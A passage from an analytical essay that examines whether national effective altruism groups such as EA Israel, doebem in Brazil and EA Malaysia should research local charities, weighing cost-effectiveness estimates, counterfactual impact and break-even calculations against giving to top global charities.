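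The programme did better at training people, as the early commenter had expected. One researcher applied for a job at GiveWell, another joined the evaluation team of an Israeli philanthropic organisation, and a third was running randomised trials in Zambia. A participant in a related hackathon was about to join Rethink Priorities' AI governance team. Some of them would probably have found similar work without Maximum Impact.

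### Would the charities have done it anyway?

EA Israel staff also estimated, mainly from interviews, the probability that each of 18 charities could have produced a similar analysis without the group's help. They concluded that the programme had been vital for 12 of them, meaning that these charities had a "negligible probability" of getting such research within three years without the programme or similar support.

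The probabilities don't support EA Israel's count of charities with a negligible chance. It defined negligible as less than 40%, and only eight charities were below that, so it must have also counted the four at exactly 40%. In any case, a 40% chance is too high to call negligible.

On average, the analyses had a 39% chance of happening without the programme. This implies that about 7 of the 18 would have happened anyway and that the programme was responsible for the other 11. If the same proportion applied to all 21, each additional analysis cost about $17,600, nearly three times the $6,300 that EA Israel announced.

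That figure depends on the probabilities, and some of them look arbitrary. Staff gave identical explanations for two charities, that each had done part of the research but knew nothing about cost-effectiveness, yet gave one a 40% chance and the other 60%. Two more charities got higher scores partly because their finished reports weren't good enough and so would have been easier to match. EA Israel had also described all 21 reports as the charities' first cost-effectiveness analyses, but four of the 18 had done some kind of effectiveness research before. Even so, most of the charities probably needed help, since few had both the money and the skills for this kind of work.

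### doebem's evaluations in Brazil

EA Israel invited charities to apply and helped them evaluate themselves. In Brazil, doebem looks for charities and does the calculations itself. Elisa Mansur and a co-founder started it in 2017 after a summer programme at Stanford, and volunteers ran it until 2022. By then it had evaluated 20 organisations and recommended three Brazilian health charities alongside three of GiveWell's. Doebem said in 2023 that it had hired its first full-time staff with about $93,000 from wealthy Brazilians and SoGive, a British group that analyses charities.

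Its current method has four phases, and it starts with charities that work on the three causes doebem had already chosen:

1. Staff search for charities online and screen dozens of them using public information, ideally keeping about 15. They drop any charity that doesn't publish enough about its work.
2. At least three staff members independently score each remaining charity on criteria such as clarity, trustworthiness and potential impact, with double weight on impact. They then meet to agree on about five.
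3. These charities fill in a detailed form and send their financial reports. Staff visit up to three of them, interview the people they serve, and grade each charity green, yellow or red on 20 criteria.
4. Staff estimate what each programme costs per year of healthy life, and the board decides what to recommend.

Few Brazilian charities have had a rigorous evaluation, so doebem starts the last phase with a good study of a similar programme elsewhere. Staff then adjust the result using five factors: how vulnerable the area is, who lives there, how old the study is, how the two programmes differ, and how well the charity is run. A factor of 1 means no expected difference.

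Suppose a study found that a water programme reduced hospital stays by 20%. If the staff set the five factors at 1.2, 1, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9, the product would be 0.78, so they would expect a reduction of about 16% in Brazil. Because the factors are multiplied, setting each one 10% too high would make the final estimate 61% too high. The staff choose the values through discussion, so another team could easily choose different ones. The area factor is also based on the hypothesis that programmes achieve more in more vulnerable places, which may be wrong where roads are bad or clinics are understaffed.

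The staff convert everything into disability-adjusted life years, which count the healthy years lost to illness and early death. Averting one is roughly equal to gaining one QALY. They include savings on healthcare and later gains in income, using GiveWell's moral weights to compare money with health. doebem says it aims to find large differences between programmes, which seems to be about as much as this method can do.

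EA Israel's researchers could use a charity's own data, which is better evidence about that charity than a study done elsewhere. But 21 charities are hard to rank when different researchers evaluate them using different data and study designs. In Brazil, one team applies the same method to every finalist, so its mistakes are more likely to affect them all in the same way. The team also hasn't promised the charities a report, so it can drop one at any stage.

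According to the EA Forum's *Doebem* page, doebem's research director, Luan Paciência, announced a new top recommendation in November 2024 that could save a life for $12,500. That is about 1.6 times the $7,600 average for GiveWell's recommendations. The real gap is probably wider, because the GiveWell total includes spending on goals other than preventing deaths, such as raising incomes. Lives saved also aren't all equivalent, since preventing a child's death usually adds many more healthy years than preventing a 60-year-old's.

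Even so, the gap is smaller than one might expect, given that GiveWell's charities mostly work in countries much poorer than Brazil. Health programmes don't necessarily cost ten times as much where incomes are ten times as high, and doebem was looking for unusually good programmes. The estimate may also be too optimistic, as the best of several estimates often is.

When it hired its first staff, doebem called the comparison with the best global charities "a material unknown" and said it would keep recommending some of them. This was a sensible precaution, and it is still needed despite the $12,500 estimate. A Brazilian donor willing to give abroad can probably save more lives by doing so. The recommendation could still be very useful to someone who will only give in Brazil.

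Doebem hoped to influence more than $5 million a year, about 0.2% of what Brazilians give to charity. There is little public evidence of how close it has come. As of May 2026, the EA Forum listed no doebem post after the November 2024 recommendation.

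## Whether a national group should do this research

EA Israel and doebem both spent money that could have gone to GiveWell's top charities. A movement that counts everyone's welfare equally needs a reason to do this. The usual one is that some resources will only ever serve one country, so someone should find out how to use them well. That reasoning holds only if five things are true:

1. A lot of money and talent will serve only one country.
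2. Some ways of using it there do far more good than others.
3. A small group can tell which ones.
4. Donors and jobseekers will act on what the group finds.
5. The work doesn't displace something better.

Context-specific research is easier to defend than the narrow kind, because it doesn't favour compatriots. But it can still be wrong, ignored or a poor use of a small group's time.

### Money and people tied to one country

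Some institutions can fund work only in a particular place. A community foundation in New York, for example, paid for a programme on the welfare of the city's wild animals. Forum readers questioned this because far more wild animals live outside cities. But the foundation could fund only projects in New York, and the money may otherwise have gone to community gardens.

Tax rules restrict ordinary donors more than rich ones. In a comment on Stumpe (2026), *Are We Underestimating Local Giving in LMICs?* (low- and middle-income countries), Felix Werdermann noted that small donors in rich countries face tax disadvantages when they support animal advocacy in places like Africa. Large donors can set up a contract that secures the tax benefit. A national group can often solve this problem by offering a tax-deductible way to give abroad. The money is then no longer restricted, so there is less reason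 to research how to spend it at home.

Donors' preference for their own country probably keeps more money at home than tax rules do, but it's hard to know how firm that preference is. During the pandemic, GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, received $114.3 million for American families and $53.7 million for its COVID-19 programme in Africa, according to one Forum commenter. EA Israel planned to "nudge" some of its donors towards charities abroad, so it must have thought their preference could change at least somewhat.

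The Croatian singer Marko Purišić, who came second at Eurovision in 2024, turned down €50,000 from the government and asked it to give the money to two children's cancer units instead. A Forum user saw this as a missed opportunity for a Croatian charity evaluator. It may have been, but he might also have considered malaria nets if someone had suggested them.

People who stay in one country can still work on global problems, for example through policy. Five members of Effective Altruism Norway argued in 2021 that the movement should support more policy work in small, well-governed countries, such as the Nordics, Singapore and New Zealand. Policy careers depend on local contacts and cultural knowledge, which people lose when they move abroad. Advocates in a small country can also reach legislators more easily. They could try out policies whose effects are uncertain, give campaigners elsewhere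 a working example, and get their country's diplomats to promote the idea.

One reader replied that the United States and China are more likely to copy their own states and provinces than Norway, and that ideas may spread too slowly to help with AI. Another doubted that a small movement could add much to governments that already have money and experts. The Norwegians conceded that people worried about urgent problems may prefer to work directly in the countries that matter most. Their argument seems strongest as career advice for people who already know Norwegian politics, which is the kind of advice context-specific research should produce.

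### How much the options differ

Mota Freitas cited a preliminary comparison in which health interventions came out about ten times as cost-effective in Nigeria as in Colombia. Nigeria is a lower-middle-income country, while Colombia, like most Latin American countries, is upper-middle-income. Mota Freitas concluded that Colombians who care about global health might do more good by working remotely for a highly effective organisation, or even by earning money in Colombia and donating to GiveWell's charities.

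However, this is a gap between countries. A donor who will only give in Colombia needs to know how much Colombian charities differ from each other, and there is much less evidence about that. When someone on the Forum asked whether Seattle had its own GiveWell, one person replied that Seattle's best and worst charities differ little compared with the best and worst in the world. Influencing people who only give locally would therefore have to be vastly easier than influencing other donors to be worth the effort.

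The comparison should use absolute differences rather than ratios. Moving $1 million from a charity that does nothing to one that produces 10 units of good per dollar adds 10 million units, the same gain as moving it from a charity that produces 95 units per dollar to one that produces 105. A mediocre local charity can therefore be worth finding if the money would otherwise have achieved nothing.

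In some countries, the best local options may also be among the best in the world. Besides Burkina Faso, Mota Freitas suggested India, Pakistan and Nigeria, whose large populations include many very poor people. These would be sensible places to try narrow local research first.

But poor countries usually have less money to redirect. Werdermann compared median incomes of $2.56 a day in Uganda and $70 in the United States. An American who earns twice the national median and gives away half would give 27 times as much as a Ugandan who does the same. A guide to local charities therefore has the best charities to recommend where donors have the least to give. India may be an exception, since it has both extreme poverty and wealthy donors. In other poor countries, foreign funders may be the best audience for research on local charities.

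### Whether a small group can find the better options

EA Malaysia's volunteers couldn't rank their top three causes, and the cost-effectiveness estimates in Israel and Brazil depended on debatable assumptions. Mota Freitas pointed out that such research could do harm even if it led donors to a charity that was better than most. This can happen when a few charities are so good that they raise the average far above the typical charity.

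Suppose a country has ten equally popular charities. Seven produce 1 unit of good per dollar, two produce 4 and one produces 50, so the average is 6.5. If a group recommends one of the charities that produce 4, and draws donations evenly from all ten, each dollar it moves does an average of 2.5 units less good than before.

This argument depends on which charities the donors gave to before. If they had all been giving to the seven weakest charities, each dollar would do 3 units more good. The outstanding charity might also have no use for extra money, just as Smoke-Free Israel had little use for it. Still, a group with a weak method should be wary of steering people who have already chosen carefully. Mota Freitas also warned that poor recommendations could damage the group's reputation.

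Local researchers have the clear advantage of knowing people. In *Far-off funders and effective global philanthropy*, Siobhan M. (2026) argued that "smart generalists" in the US and Europe miss effective organisations in poor countries because neither side knows the other exists. Someone who has worked in Ghanaian healthcare will also make better assumptions about a Ghanaian health grant than an outsider after a few days of reading. Siobhan M. was drawing on experience as a grantmaker, but admitted to having no empirical evidence that more local grantmaking would do better.

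In July 2026, Neal Lesh proposed a narrower role for local organisations, in which they would deliver programmes that researchers have already shown to be cost-effective rather than find out from scratch what works. Lesh helps run Connect, a platform that pays local organisations for each service they deliver, after checking photos, locations and other digital records. By that month, 58 organisations in 14 countries had delivered more than 1.5 million services through Connect.

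In 2025 Connect funded 40 organisations to bring vitamin A, deworming pills or treatments for diarrhoea to young children. Almost all started with contracts of less than $5,000. Five performed too poorly to continue, another five finished their trials after the money had run out, and the other 30 got larger contracts. Small first contracts are a cheap way to find out who can do a job, which is much easier than comparing charities that do completely different things. But the platform mainly checks that workers delivered the service, which doesn't by itself show that children's health improved. Lesh also has a stake in the idea, and described the post as partly a pitch to donors.

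A national group in Nigeria might do more good by finding capable organisations to run proven programmes than by ranking every cause in the country.

### Whether people act on the findings

*Would it be a good idea to create a 'GiveWell' for U.S. charities?* describes how GiveWell recommended American charities for four years, then stopped in 2011. GiveWell had decided that work on education and economic opportunity in the United States was much less cost-effective than work on global health, and donors were giving relatively little to the American charities it recommended.

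The same post suggests that a new evaluator might do better by covering a wider range of causes, such as bail funds and legal help for immigrants, and by appealing to donors' sense of justice. That might attract people who find GiveWell's approach cold. But donors who choose a charity mainly out of sympathy for its cause may not care much which charity an evaluator prefers.

EA Israel's website moved only $10,000 in about a month. A fundraiser with ten years' experience wrote on the Forum that winning over new donors can take years and fails far more often than it succeeds, because people rarely support a cause they have no existing connection to. Giving can also be tied to family rather than country. Nick Laing, who works in healthcare in Uganda, estimated that nurses there spend a quarter of their income on relatives' school fees, medical bills and other needs. Laing had never heard of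 a local person giving to an international charity. A list of Uganda's best charities would have little effect on the money nurses spend on their relatives.

There is some evidence that people in poorer countries will respond to a direct request to give. Stumpe reported that about 250 people completed a section on effective giving in a course run by Animal Advocacy Africa. Nearly 20 of them pledged to give, including four who pledged at least 10% of their income. This was a first experiment among people already interested in animals, and how much they will give is unknown.

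### What else the group could do

Chua never thought that every group should do this research, and proposed six tests:

- **Capacity:** the team has at least six spare hours a week between them for six months.
- **Knowledge:** they have done most of the reading in an introductory effective altruism course.
- **Comparative advantage:** they have completed at least one six-month research project.
- **Scope:** they can work across the whole country.
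- **Risks:** they have considered whether the research could put anyone in danger, since civil society work is risky in some countries.
- **Opportunity costs:** nothing else they could do with the time would be more valuable.

These tests are useful, but the last one matters most. EA Malaysia's inexperienced volunteers would probably have failed the third. By September 2020, Chua had spent about 270 of 1,229 working hours that year on local priorities research, and admitted to lowering its quality to meet deadlines.

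The obvious alternative is to persuade more people to give to the best charities anywhere. Giving What We Can asks people to pledge 10% of their income to effective charities. *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* (Whitfield, 2025) estimated that each dollar the organisation spent caused $6 to go to highly effective charities, after allowing for donations people would have made anyway. The estimate fell from $30 for 2020–2022, partly because costs rose and pledges grew more slowly, and partly because the method changed.

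The estimate falls to $0.90 under a combination of pessimistic assumptions, which would mean the organisation moved less money than it spent. The organisation was also evaluating itself, and a new national group might do much worse. But $6 is a reasonable first guess at what good outreach can achieve.

Besides taking time, local research could lead a group far from its original aims without the group deciding to change them. Mota Freitas worried that local projects would attract people who care mainly about local problems, who would then start more local projects. None of the groups described here has clearly drifted in this way, but most are young and small, so this is weak reassurance. Mota Freitas thought the research was safest for mature groups that could already help everyone interested in global causes.

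### A break-even illustration

Suppose a dollar does 1 unit of good at the best global charity, 0.1 units at the best local charity, and 0.01 units at a typical local charity. These values are assumptions, although the tenfold gap between the best global and best local charities matches the rough comparison of Nigeria and Colombia.

Each dollar that a group moves from a typical local charity to the best one then adds 0.09 units. EA Israel's research programme cost $224,000, which would have produced 224,000 units at the best global charity. A group that spends this much must therefore redirect about $2.5 million to break even. At $10,000 a month, this would take more than 20 years.

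But if a recommendation persuades someone to give a dollar to the best local charity instead of the best global one, the world loses 0.9 units, which cancels the benefit of ten redirected dollars. Even free research would do net harm if more than one in eleven of the dollars it moved came from the best global charity.

The answer changes a lot if the best local charity reaches 0.5:

| | Best local charity at 0.1 | Best local charity at 0.5 |
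|---|---|---|
| Gain per redirected dollar | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Break-even against giving $224,000 to the best global charity | $2.5 million | $457,000 |
| Break-even against outreach that moves $6 per dollar | $14.9 million | $2.7 million |
| Redirected dollars that one dollar lost from global giving cancels | 10 | About 1 |

A value of 0.5 isn't absurd. Doebem's figure for the cost of saving a life through its recommended Brazilian charity implies a value of about 0.6, though that is probably too high.

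Cheaper research can also be worthwhile when it redirects much less money. Chua thought a useful project needed at least 100 hours. If volunteers' time is worth $20 an hour, that's $2,000, and the group would need to redirect only about $22,000 to justify it, even with the best local charity at 0.1. This favours short projects for a particular donor over large public programmes, provided that 100 hours is enough to find a good charity.

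An earlier calculation in the proposal for an American GiveWell produced a higher threshold. It assumed that GiveWell's charities were 100 times as effective as the best American ones and that 20 employees could each have taken better-paid jobs and donated $10,000 a year. The evaluator would have to move $20 million a year to make up for the lost $200,000. Even this is too low if the evaluator pays salaries with donations that would otherwise have gone to GiveWell's charities.

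These calculations assume that the money would otherwise have gone to charity. Siobhan M. pointed out in a 2024 defence of the local food pantry that this is often not the case. A young professional who gives to a pantry may eat out less, and the pantry does more good than a third restaurant meal that week. In the illustration, getting someone to give an extra dollar to the best local charity would add 0.1 units, minus the enjoyment the donor gives up.

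This is a good reason not to scold people for giving to food pantries, but a weaker reason to research the pantries, because someone who has decided to give more could give the extra money to malaria prevention. Siobhan M. agreed that nobody should move money from malaria nets to a charity in a rich country.

### Benefits beyond the money moved

Chua expected local research to help with outreach as well as careers. Once AI safety looked promising in Singapore, for example, it made sense to approach university computer science departments. But Chua was convinced about AI before ranking Singapore's causes, so this benefit needed little research.

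Sjir Hoeijmakers argued that even narrow local research might sometimes be the best thing for a group to do from an impartial point of view. People may be more willing to hear that their money does more good abroad if the person telling them clearly knows and cares about problems at home. Mota Freitas accepted that this made the research more important, but thought groups could learn enough without evaluating charities. The comparison of Colombia and Nigeria, for example, gives an organiser in Bogotá something concrete to say without requiring a list of recommended charities.

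Hoeijmakers also thought the work could train charity researchers. Several participants in EA Israel's programme went on to related work, which offers some support for this. Mota Freitas replied that people could get similar training by trying to reproduce GiveWell's analyses. They would be studying charities that might deserve donations, and could compare their answers with those of experienced researchers. But local evaluation does teach people how to work with a charity's staff and messy records, which they can't learn from a published spreadsheet.

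The most valuable indirect benefit would be leading local donors to give globally. GiveDirectly said its American cash programme had led to a very large increase in donations for people in extreme poverty abroad. Mota Freitas looked briefly at earlier years' donations, found no sign of a similar rise, and became much more optimistic about local work. But the increase came in 2020, when the pandemic might have changed people's giving anyway. GiveDirectly had also built up its international programme first, and deliberately drew attention to it when the American one was in the news. A national group that recommends only local charities has no such programme to offer the donors it attracts.

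A group can also try to raise money for highly effective charities from local donors without ranking local charities. Giving Multiplier, a donation website that grew out of research at Harvard, lets people split a gift between their favourite charity, such as a local one, and a highly effective one, and adds money as an incentive. An outside evaluator estimated that the site raised between $5.40 and $18 for effective charities per dollar spent from September 2020 to December 2023, after subtracting what donors would have given anyway. For an extra dollar spent in 2024, the estimate ranged from 32 cents to $34.
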